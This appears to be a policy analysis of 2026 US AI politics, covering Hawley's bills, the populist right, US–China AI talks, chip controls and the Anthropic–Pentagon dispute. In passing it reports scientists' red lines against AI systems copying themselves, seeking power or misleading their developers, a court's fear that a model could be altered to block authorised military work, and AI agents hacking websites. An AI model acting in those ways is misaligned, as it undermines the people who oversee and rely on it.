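In September 2026, after swarms of AI agents hacked into public websites, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election. Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

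Hawley then proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that he had introduced the bill with Chris Murphy, another Connecticut Democrat. Hawley's bill to ban AI companions for minors has got furthest. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

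### How the two bills fit together

The Decoupling Act is aimed at China, but its penalties apply to Americans. It could fine Microsoft, which runs a well-known AI laboratory in Beijing, but not DeepSeek. In Hawley's view, the technology companies that helped China catch up are now building machines to replace American workers, and both of his bills would restrain those companies.

Senator Hawley explained the second half of this view in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), a gathering of the populist right. He criticized transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. His office's *ICYMI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the transhumanist ideal "rejects the common man's worth". He also warned that the AI revolution, on its present course, "only entrenches the power" of those who already have the most, according to WORLD's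 *The right’s looming war over AI*.

Few safety advocates would put it that way. Some of the field's founders were transhumanists themselves. Nick Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 model of an AI race, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

The difference would matter if Congress passed the testing bill. Suppose a model always obeys its owner and can do the work of a million truck drivers. A safety advocate might worry about the drivers but would say the model had passed the most important test. Hawley would see a disaster for working people, and his bill's definition of an adverse incident supports that view. If officials spent most of their time on job losses, safety advocates would have won compulsory testing with little focus on the danger they care about most.

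Hawley is still unusually valuable to AI safety advocates because he is a China hawk who does not accept China as an excuse for not regulating American companies. He held a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September 2026 (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Three of the five witnesses came from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project, which study the dangers of advanced AI. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, asked for compulsory evaluations during development and internal use, the stages where Hawley's testing bill is weakest.

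Most of the other Republicans at the hearing talked about competition. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted to keep innovating to avoid falling behind China. These senators used fear of China as a reason to regulate American developers lightly, while safety advocates have used the same fear to win Republican votes for chip controls.

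### Bannon and the movement

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, is the best-known opponent of advanced AI on the right outside Congress. He denounced AI from the main stage at the same NatCon conference. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had warned on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 that the chip controls would signal an arms race to China, also spoke there. Miller called AI developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation" and apostates to the faith.

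Miller later confronted Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, and told him that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatism, according to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. One audience member argued that AI was a bigger threat to the movement than the Chinese Communist Party, UnHerd reports. But Sankar was also an invited speaker, and the movement had not settled its position on AI.

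The following month Bannon signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI. The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now runs a Tsinghua research institute, also signed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.

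People who disagree about China could easily sign the statement because it does not mention China or explain how anyone would enforce the ban. Hawley's Decoupling Act would make it illegal for an American signer to work with Yao on the science the statement calls for.

The disagreement became public on 15 September 2026, when the institute hosted Bannon on stage in Washington with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and he wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party first and regulate American companies afterwards, according to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026).

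Bannon's order is a problem for anyone who wants to stop superintelligence everywhere. A quarantine would slow Chinese developers, but the record of the chip controls suggests it would not stop them. An American ban would then leave China free to continue, the objection most Republicans already make to regulation. Sanders's treaty would deal with this if Beijing agreed and inspectors could verify that both sides complied.

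The two men also disagreed about who should act. Sanders wants Congress to pass a law, while Bannon would rather have Trump use his executive powers, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). Trump, however, had dismissed the danger as a hoax the day before.

### Which Republicans to work with

Safety advocates disagree about whether these populists are worth seeking as allies. Those in favour say that allies do not have to agree on everything, and that Bannon's listeners can help stop superintelligence even if they oppose it because it offends God or threatens their jobs. The populists also have voter support, which safety advocates mostly lack.

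Sceptics reply that many populist complaints, such as chatbots with left-wing opinions, have little to do with catastrophe. People who want to leave the United Nations are also unlikely to support joint controls with China on computing power. Some doubt that the alliance would survive an order from Trump.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, wants safety advocates to make a deal with the populists' rivals instead. These rivals, the "tech right," are Silicon Valley investors and executives who joined Trump's coalition and want fast AI development with few rules. Their most prominent member, David Sacks, has often attacked safety advocates. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht proposes a narrow exchange in which the tech right gets a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and safety advocates get federal safety rules for frontier AI.

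Leicht thinks the tech right needs such a deal more than it realises. It has money and expertise but few voters, so it does best on subjects the public ignores. As AI starts to affect jobs, children and electricity bills, other Republicans will have reasons to turn against it. He thinks the tech right would waste its $100 million political fund, Leading the Future, by spending it on fighting safety advocates. He also suggests that Sacks attacks the safety movement because doing so offends nobody who matters to him, as the Republican Party has no "AI safety senators".

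His argument matters to safety advocates mostly because of who he thinks would replace the tech right. He expects populists who understand the technology poorly and would obstruct useful AI and push dangerous work into secrecy. He calls bills like Hawley and Blumenthal's "congressional self-promotion" and doubts that their sponsors would keep the same priorities if they had to govern. He also sees an advantage in a divided Republican Party, because outsiders can use one faction to block the other.

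One objection to allying with the tech right is that it cannot be trusted. Leicht admits that safety advocates fear it would betray them after they helped it, and he says it would have to stop attacking them before they could work together. Another objection is that the tech right let Nvidia sell chips to China. Leicht replies that Jensen Huang now has direct influence with Trump, so removing Sacks and his allies might not bring the restrictions back. Huang's personal lobbying over the H20 supports this. Leicht also concedes that anyone who thinks slower deployment would make AI safer has a reason to prefer the populists.

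Neither strategy has fared well in 2026. Leicht was right that Hawley's frontier bill was unlikely to pass, but the White House did not offer binding safety rules either. On 29 September, AI executives met Trump and signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

Something like Leicht's exchange appeared in the Senate that month. Negotiators had a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block a model goes further than anything in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

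A third group of safety advocates would rather work with moderates in both parties. Their best argument is that, because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, Democrats will still need some Republican senators after taking over in January. Hawley, who already writes AI bills with Democrats, is an obvious one to ask. Solender lists several bipartisan efforts in the House, including a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" that a person can use.

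Safety advocates can often work with both populists and other China hawks. They worked with hawks in both parties on chip bills that populist groups such as American Compass also backed in an August 2026 letter. State AI laws make this harder, because safety advocates who supported a deal to override them would probably lose the support of Hawley and other populists, who helped to defeat a proposed ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

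## Did the security framing damage US–China talks on AI risk?

Bernie Sanders wants a treaty to pause advanced AI, which would need Xi Jinping's agreement. Critics of the alliance between AI safety advocates and China hawks think the alliance has made that agreement harder to get. In their view, years of chip controls and talk of beating China have convinced Beijing that "safety" is a cover for holding the country back.

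The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI risk several times since 2023, though chip controls were always in force and Chinese officials have complained about them throughout. There is little sign that the controls stopped the talks, and even less that safety advocates' security framing did.

### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Fudan University traces the official dialogue to that meeting. US and Chinese officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

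Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation. In Geneva they raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second session before Biden left office.

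Biden and Xi did reach one agreement, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024. The Lima statement had no means of verification and did not cover AI that escapes human control in a laboratory or a data centre.

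The US and China held no official AI talks in 2025. When Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea that October, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI as an area where the two countries could cooperate. They did not agree to a dialogue until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed the agreement a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

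The dialogue began in September as part of the two countries' eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the US one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither defines what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

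Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what safety advocates want from such talks. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

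Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military agreement.

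Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue for November, but neither mentions one in its public accounts of Shenzhen. After three years, the official talks had produced a nuclear pledge, a warning channel with undefined triggers, a military commitment that only one side has described, and a plan to compare tests.

### What the scientists agreed

Scientists from the two countries have gone further in unofficial talks. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At their first meeting, in England in October 2023, they said that governments should require developers to register the most capable models and that developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

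In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, an AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It also should not be able to mislead its developers about whether it could do these things. The group met again in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, where it asked governments to agree on red lines they could verify.

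The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run an older series of talks, focused on military AI, since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has led the Chinese participants. The two sides have worked on basics such as a shared glossary, which is useful because officials from the two countries may mean different things by "autonomous". Separately, the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, which is Canadian, met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported.

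Apart from the early Brookings meetings, all of this happened after the first chip controls, so the controls did not persuade leading Chinese scientists that AI safety was an American trick. But people who distrust the subject are unlikely to attend a conference about it, and those who do attend can't commit their governments to anything. The official agreements so far don't mention self-improving or deceptive AI systems, both of which the attendees' red lines cover.

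### Does Beijing think "safety" means containment?

A 2025 essay in the Cairo Review makes the charge most strongly. It says American policy "has blocked" progress toward international rules for AI safety and will continue to, because no rules can work globally without China. Its writer was in a closed meeting at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 when China introduced its own network of AI safety organisations. The essay also points out that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could cause safety catastrophes, but later became a strong supporter of beating China.

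Chinese officials have linked chip controls with AI governance. Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and the next day Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative accepts the need for testing and human control, and also opposes using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. At the meeting near San Francisco where he agreed to the AI talks, Xi told Biden that holding back China's technology was a way to contain the country's development. Yang Tao's delegation complained about the restrictions again in Geneva.

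However, Chinese officials mostly object to the measures and to the phrase "national security". After the October 2022 rules, the foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. It responded similarly to the November 2026 rule on rented chips, when Guo said the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security" to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

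The Chinese embassy's July 2026 statement on the three chip bills, which Chow quotes, is also about trade and supply chains. The embassy's spokesman rejected "negative content about China" in the defence bill. He did not mention AI safety, although Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety groups had publicly supported the bills.

This is some evidence against the charge, since a government that considered AI safety a pretext might be expected to say so when safety groups were campaigning against it. But to win votes in Washington, safety advocates adopted the phrase that Beijing distrusts. The problem is worse in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security.

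Chinese state media reacted with hostility to Amodei's September 2026 slowdown plan, which also included tighter chip controls. This is the clearest case of harm, since the security argument made a safety proposal easier to dismiss. But Xi agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel the same month, so the harm did not extend to the government talks.

Chinese participants in unofficial talks tend to blame the wider US–China relationship. Fu Ying said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were harming efforts to manage AI's risks. Chip controls are part of that relationship, as are Taiwan, tariffs and military rivalry. Zilan Qian focuses more specifically on the controls in her essay against calling them "AI safety". She argues that they give Chinese people reason for distrust, but she does not report why officials made a particular decision.

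The American chip industry now makes a version of the argument. In September 2026, Nvidia's trade group and its allies told Congress that the chip-tracking bill would "directly undermine American diplomatic engagement", Roll Call reports. They meant that foreign customers would lose trust in American products. The groups represent companies that sell those products, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

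### The dates

If chip controls prevented talks, there should have been less contact when Washington tightened the controls and more when it relaxed them. The table puts the main dates side by side.

| Period | What Washington did about chips | What happened on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Introduced the first sweeping controls | No official AI talks existed |
| October and November 2023 | Tightened the controls | China signed a declaration on AI risk at a British summit and agreed to talks with Biden |
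| May 2024 | Kept the controls and refused to discuss them | First official session, in Geneva |
| November and December 2024 | Restricted more chipmaking equipment and memory two weeks after Lima | Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | Blocked the H20, then allowed it; approved the H200 in December | No official AI talks |
| May to September 2026 | Licensed H200 sales while Congress advanced tighter bills | AI dialogue and incident channel |
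| November 2026 | Restricted rented chips | Xi called for more coordination on AI risk |

The timing is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the security framing had damaged the talks. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules. The two governments held no AI talks in the second half of 2025, when Trump allowed H20 sales again and then approved the H200.

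The most direct test of whether the security framing damaged the talks came in November 2026. On 6 November, Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about new American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department published its rule on rented chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together more on AI risk.

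So Beijing can object to a chip measure and still talk about AI. But Xi was hosting a major summit and had several reasons to keep the meeting friendly. His behaviour that day may not show how Chinese officials will act in technical sessions.

A supporter of the charge could also argue that the chip sales Trump approved in 2025 slowly built the goodwill that led to the May 2026 agreement, and the table can't rule this out. The dates show only whether the governments met, so they can't show whether, without the controls, officials in Geneva would have held a second session or begun comparing safety tests in 2024.

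The Biden administration insisted that its controls were narrow and not meant to contain China, and it got one session of talks and one sentence about nuclear weapons. The Trump administration got a regular dialogue and an incident channel even though it talks openly about winning the AI race. This suggests that Beijing pays less attention to American slogans than the critics assume. It doesn't show that boasting helps, because Trump has also been much friendlier to Xi personally and more willing to sell China chips.

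### Why else were the talks so thin?

Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted US–China talks more clearly than chip controls have. In August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing has never publicly given chip controls as its reason for cancelling an AI session.

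The choice of delegates did not help the Geneva talks. A specialist in US relations led China's delegation, which suggests that China saw the session mainly as part of those relations. The Americans sent Chhabra, who had worked on the chip controls and had been a fellow at CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. He later joined Anthropic. Chinese officials would have been right about him if they suspected that the people discussing AI safety were also restricting China's access to chips. But there is no public evidence that his presence affected the outcome, and any White House technology official of the time would have defended the same policy.

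The change of administration is a simpler explanation for the gap in the talks in 2025. Trump replaced the officials who had run them, and his vice president used the Paris summit to mock concern about AI safety. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and in the same speech complained about a shortage of AI chips. For most of that year, Washington seems to have been less interested than Beijing in a formal dialogue on AI safety.

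Both governments had more reason to talk by 2026. In April Anthropic restricted a model because it was so good at hacking, and over the summer AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. Relations between the two countries had also improved. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the May summit was mainly about redefining the long-term relationship, as interest in "decoupling" fell on both sides. The AI agreement may have been a by-product of that truce, in which case it could disappear if the truce ends.

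Beijing also wants the controls lifted and may use AI talks to press for it. It could do so without believing that AI safety is a cover, since a negotiator can take a danger seriously and still demand concessions before cooperating on it. China's domestic behaviour suggests that it does take the danger seriously. In July 2024, two months after Geneva, the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. That December, the month Washington extended its controls, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments. Whatever the quality of those commitments, the companies were not treating safety as a foreign plot.

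China's absence from some safety bodies probably hurt the talks too. When Washington launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, China was not a member. It had no official institute at the time, which gave the organisers a practical excuse. But the network was the natural place for government scientists to compare tests, and leaving China out may have harmed technical cooperation more than any speech about the AI race.

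### Chips as a bargaining counter

Defenders say the controls give Washington leverage. Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the two countries could set up a safety protocol only because America was ahead in AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In his view, China would have little reason to negotiate if it were ahead.

The United States was also ahead of China in AI in 2024 and got very little from the Geneva talks, so a lead may help but was not enough then. It is also unclear whether China joined the 2026 dialogue because it was behind, since AI agents that break into computers endanger the leading country too.

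Using chips as leverage also requires a willingness to trade them for something. In 2024 the Biden administration told reporters that it would not trade them. The Trump administration has been very willing, but it traded chips for rare earths, a calmer trade relationship and a share of Nvidia's revenue. Roll Call quotes Chuck Schumer's complaint that Trump is the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". There is no public sign that the administration ever offered a chip licence in exchange for a safety commitment.

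Elizabeth Warren said at the same news conference that Congress should set the rules by law and take them out of the talks with China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would partly do this by banning sales of the best chips. It would stop a president who might trade the controls away for too little, but it would also stop him from offering the chips in return for something safety advocates want, such as inspections of Chinese data centres. Supporters of the bill could answer that Congress can change the law for a good enough agreement, and that lifting a restriction is worth more to Beijing if Trump can't casually drop it. But Beijing would then have to bargain with Congress, which is slower and less predictable.

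China has made the chips less useful in negotiations by refusing to buy many of those it is allowed to buy. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 after Shenzhen. Chatham House argues that Washington's approach of withholding or trading chips is out of date, because developers increasingly improve their models through better methods. It also objects that the policy changes too often for allies to plan around. The same inconsistency weakens an offer to Beijing, since the H20 went from permitted to banned to permitted within about three months.

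Chipmaking equipment may be better leverage, since China still depends on foreign machines and servicing. But America would need Dutch and Japanese agreement to offer equipment in a deal, and hawks would be even less willing to trade away equipment than chips.

### The Cold War comparison

The United States negotiated with the Soviet Union for decades while restricting its access to technology. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced computers, machine tools and other useful goods from the Soviet bloc. During that period, the two superpowers set up a hotline, banned most nuclear tests, and limited their missiles and missile defences.

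The closest parallel to recent events is from 1987, when Americans learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had illegally sold Moscow machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. That December, Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" four years earlier, signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. So technology controls, a smuggling scandal and harsh language don't make agreements impossible.

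But the Soviet Union already had all the missiles it needed. The treaties limited what it had built for itself, while CoCom restricted what it could buy. Washington already restricts China's access to AI chips, which are also the most obvious thing for a treaty to limit. If the US and China agreed to freeze their computing power at today's levels, China would be accepting a gap that the export controls helped create. American officials could also count Soviet missile silos from satellites, but neither the US nor China can yet verify what the other's chips are computing.

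An earlier case fits the asymmetry better. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union saw this as a plan to stop it from building a bomb while the United States temporarily kept its own, and refused. It tested its first bomb in 1949. It might have refused any plan, because Stalin badly wanted the bomb. Still, a government that is behind has good reason to be suspicious when the country that is ahead proposes limits, even sincerely.

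This is a more serious problem for safety advocates than the tone of their arguments. Even if they had never mentioned China, Beijing would have noticed that the controls left it behind and that a freeze would keep it there. Advocates could make a freeze more acceptable to Beijing by supporting limits that apply first or mainly to the leading American companies, but their hawkish allies have been least willing to pass that kind of measure.

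### What would change the verdict

Current evidence suggests that the controls gave Beijing a lasting grievance and took up part of the agenda, but other causes explain the gaps in the talks at least as well. The safety advocates' language seems to have had even less effect, because the advocates were only one influence on the controls and most Chinese complaints are about the controls themselves.

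Evidence from the Chinese side could overturn this conclusion. The most useful would be testimony from members of Yang's delegation, or documents showing that Beijing turned down a second session in 2024 because of the chip rules. Evidence that Chinese technical experts had agreed to share test results, but their superiors cancelled the exchange after a new American restriction, would also matter. Evidence that Washington had traded a chip licence or equipment permit for a Chinese safety commitment would support the leverage argument.

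Better evidence may come soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, while Congress considers the defence bill with its three chip measures, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to test the relationship. The critics will have the direct evidence they now lack if the bill passes and Beijing suspends the AI dialogue in response, as it suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. Their case will be much weaker if Chinese officials denounce the law but still meet to compare model tests.

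## What the cases share and where the two agendas part

The talks with Beijing are the last of ten cases in which AI safety advocates and China hawks each wanted something from the same policy. The table lists what each camp hoped for and what had happened by early December 2026.

| Case | What AI safety advocates wanted | What China hawks wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip controls of October 2022** | Fewer competitors in a race, though many were uneasy | A weaker Chinese army and chip industry | In force, with many changes |
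| **Two strategy papers on superintelligence** | Time for safety work, or deterrence of reckless projects | An American lead | Neither is official policy |
| **Security at AI companies** | No stolen models without safeguards | No theft by Chinese spies | Mostly voluntary guidance |
| **Blocking H20 and H200 sales** | More time for careful developers | No good chips for China's army | Washington allowed both; Beijing kept most out |
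| **GAIN AI Act** | Less compute for Chinese developers | American buyers first | Dropped in December 2025 |
| **Chip Security Act** | A method that could later verify limits on AI | Fewer smuggled chips | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill; not yet law |
| **AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts** | Compute kept where governments could regulate it | No top chips or chipmaking tools for China | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill; not yet law |
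| **Government testing of models** | A search for dangerous abilities, including loss of control | Comparisons with Chinese models | Voluntary for American companies |
| **Hawley's two main AI bills** | Compulsory tests | Separation from Chinese AI | Neither passed |
| **US–China talks on AI** | Shared tests and eventually limits | No concessions on chips | A dialogue and a warning channel |

None of these measures has become a federal law limiting what an American company may train or release. Elizabeth Warren, whom Faisal quotes, said in summary that the three chip bills would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and tag every chip that leaves the country. American AI developers could comply with all of that without changing how they build a model.

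The defence law of December 2025 is a useful sample because lawmakers tried to attach so many AI measures to it. Congress expanded the limits on American investment in China, which John Moolenaar welcomed in a statement quoted by Kharon. It also told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess the AI models it develops or buys, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Negotiators left out the GAIN AI Act and, as Fox News reported, a measure to override state AI laws. Safety advocates had opposed that override, so its omission was a gain for them, but it only preserved rules that states had already made.

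Being tough on China was not enough to pass a bill, since the GAIN AI Act and Hawley's Decoupling Act both failed. The White House's position seems to have mattered more. Biden's officials wrote the 2022 controls and Trump's wrote the November 2026 rule on rented chips, while the GAIN AI Act failed against White House opposition. The three chip bills got as far as they did partly because the Megaspeed scandal made them harder to oppose.

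How much a measure would burden AI developers may matter too. Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act, and several developers welcomed government help against spies and distillation. Congress has yet to pass a measure that would burden them heavily. Ten overlapping cases can't establish a rule, but safety advocates have little reason, based on these, to expect that the next chip bill will lead to a law on frontier AI.

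The US government once restricted an American developer over a safety problem, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. National security powers can therefore serve a safety purpose, although senior officials later pressed to restore access to the models.

### Rules for American developers

China hawks disagree about binding rules. Hawley wants compulsory tests. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican and longtime hawk, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act with four colleagues in December 2024, just before he retired. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review whether frontier models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The bill expired when that Congress ended weeks later.

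Most hawks have asked American companies for a different kind of restraint. At a Washington conference for politicians and technology executives in March 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson asked the executives to accept "some minor constraints" compared with their foreign competitors. Munis reports that he was urging them to keep chips, data centres and infrastructure in the United States and away from its rivals (*Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, 2026). A company could do this and still train a model it did not know how to control.

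The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws is weak evidence of what any particular hawk thinks of rules for AI companies. Tom Cotton and Jim Banks voted with the majority, but so did Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, because by then it had obviously lost.

### Building faster

Many hawks want chip controls but also want to build American AI faster. At the same conference, Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to "outcompete" China, while Shyam Sankar of Palantir agreed with defensive measures but also wanted to "play offense".

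A safety advocate who supports the same controls usually wants America to use some of the resulting lead to go slower, for example by waiting between generations of models, as Dario Amodei has proposed. Scott would probably see this as helping Beijing. He and the advocate could support the same chip bill and still disagree about how to use the lead it produced.

Sankar's position leaves some room for compromise. He said American AI companies were "obsessed with this pursuit of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), and that in places this had become a pathology. He thought Chinese companies were a little more practical. A hawk who mainly wants AI in factories and the armed forces could accept limits on superintelligence without giving up much. But Sankar's example of the pathology was gloomy talk about jobs, so he may be just as impatient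 with warnings about catastrophe.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic agrees with the hawks about chips more than almost any other technology company does, but this did not protect it when it disagreed with the Pentagon about military use of its Claude models. Those models were the first frontier AI on the government's classified networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

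Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

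Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

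Hegseth's side has a serious argument. Elected officials and the law decide what American forces may do, and a general can't plan around a product whose maker might refuse in the middle of a war. A safety advocate can answer that "lawful" is a weak limit when there is still little law on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. A system that nobody fully understands is also a poor choice for selecting targets without a person involved. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought from another company without blacklisting Anthropic.

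The dispute did not divide people neatly into hawks and safety advocates. Vincent reports that 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the court to rehear the case and called the security rationale a pretext. One of them, Jake Sullivan, had argued in 2022 for the largest possible lead over China. But the episode shows a risk in framing AI as a security issue. If AI is vital to national security, officials have a reason to want full control over it, including the limits its developers set. There is no sign that Anthropic's arguments about China caused Hegseth's demand, but they did not protect the company from it.

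### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Most safety advocates worry about highly capable ones from any country, while many hawks worry mainly about those from Chinese developers.

The November 2026 report by Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, contains good evidence for both worries. They spent seven months examining why companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. They also describe a September finding by an American AI developer that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take only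 a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen add that an attacker recently breached several large South Korean banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

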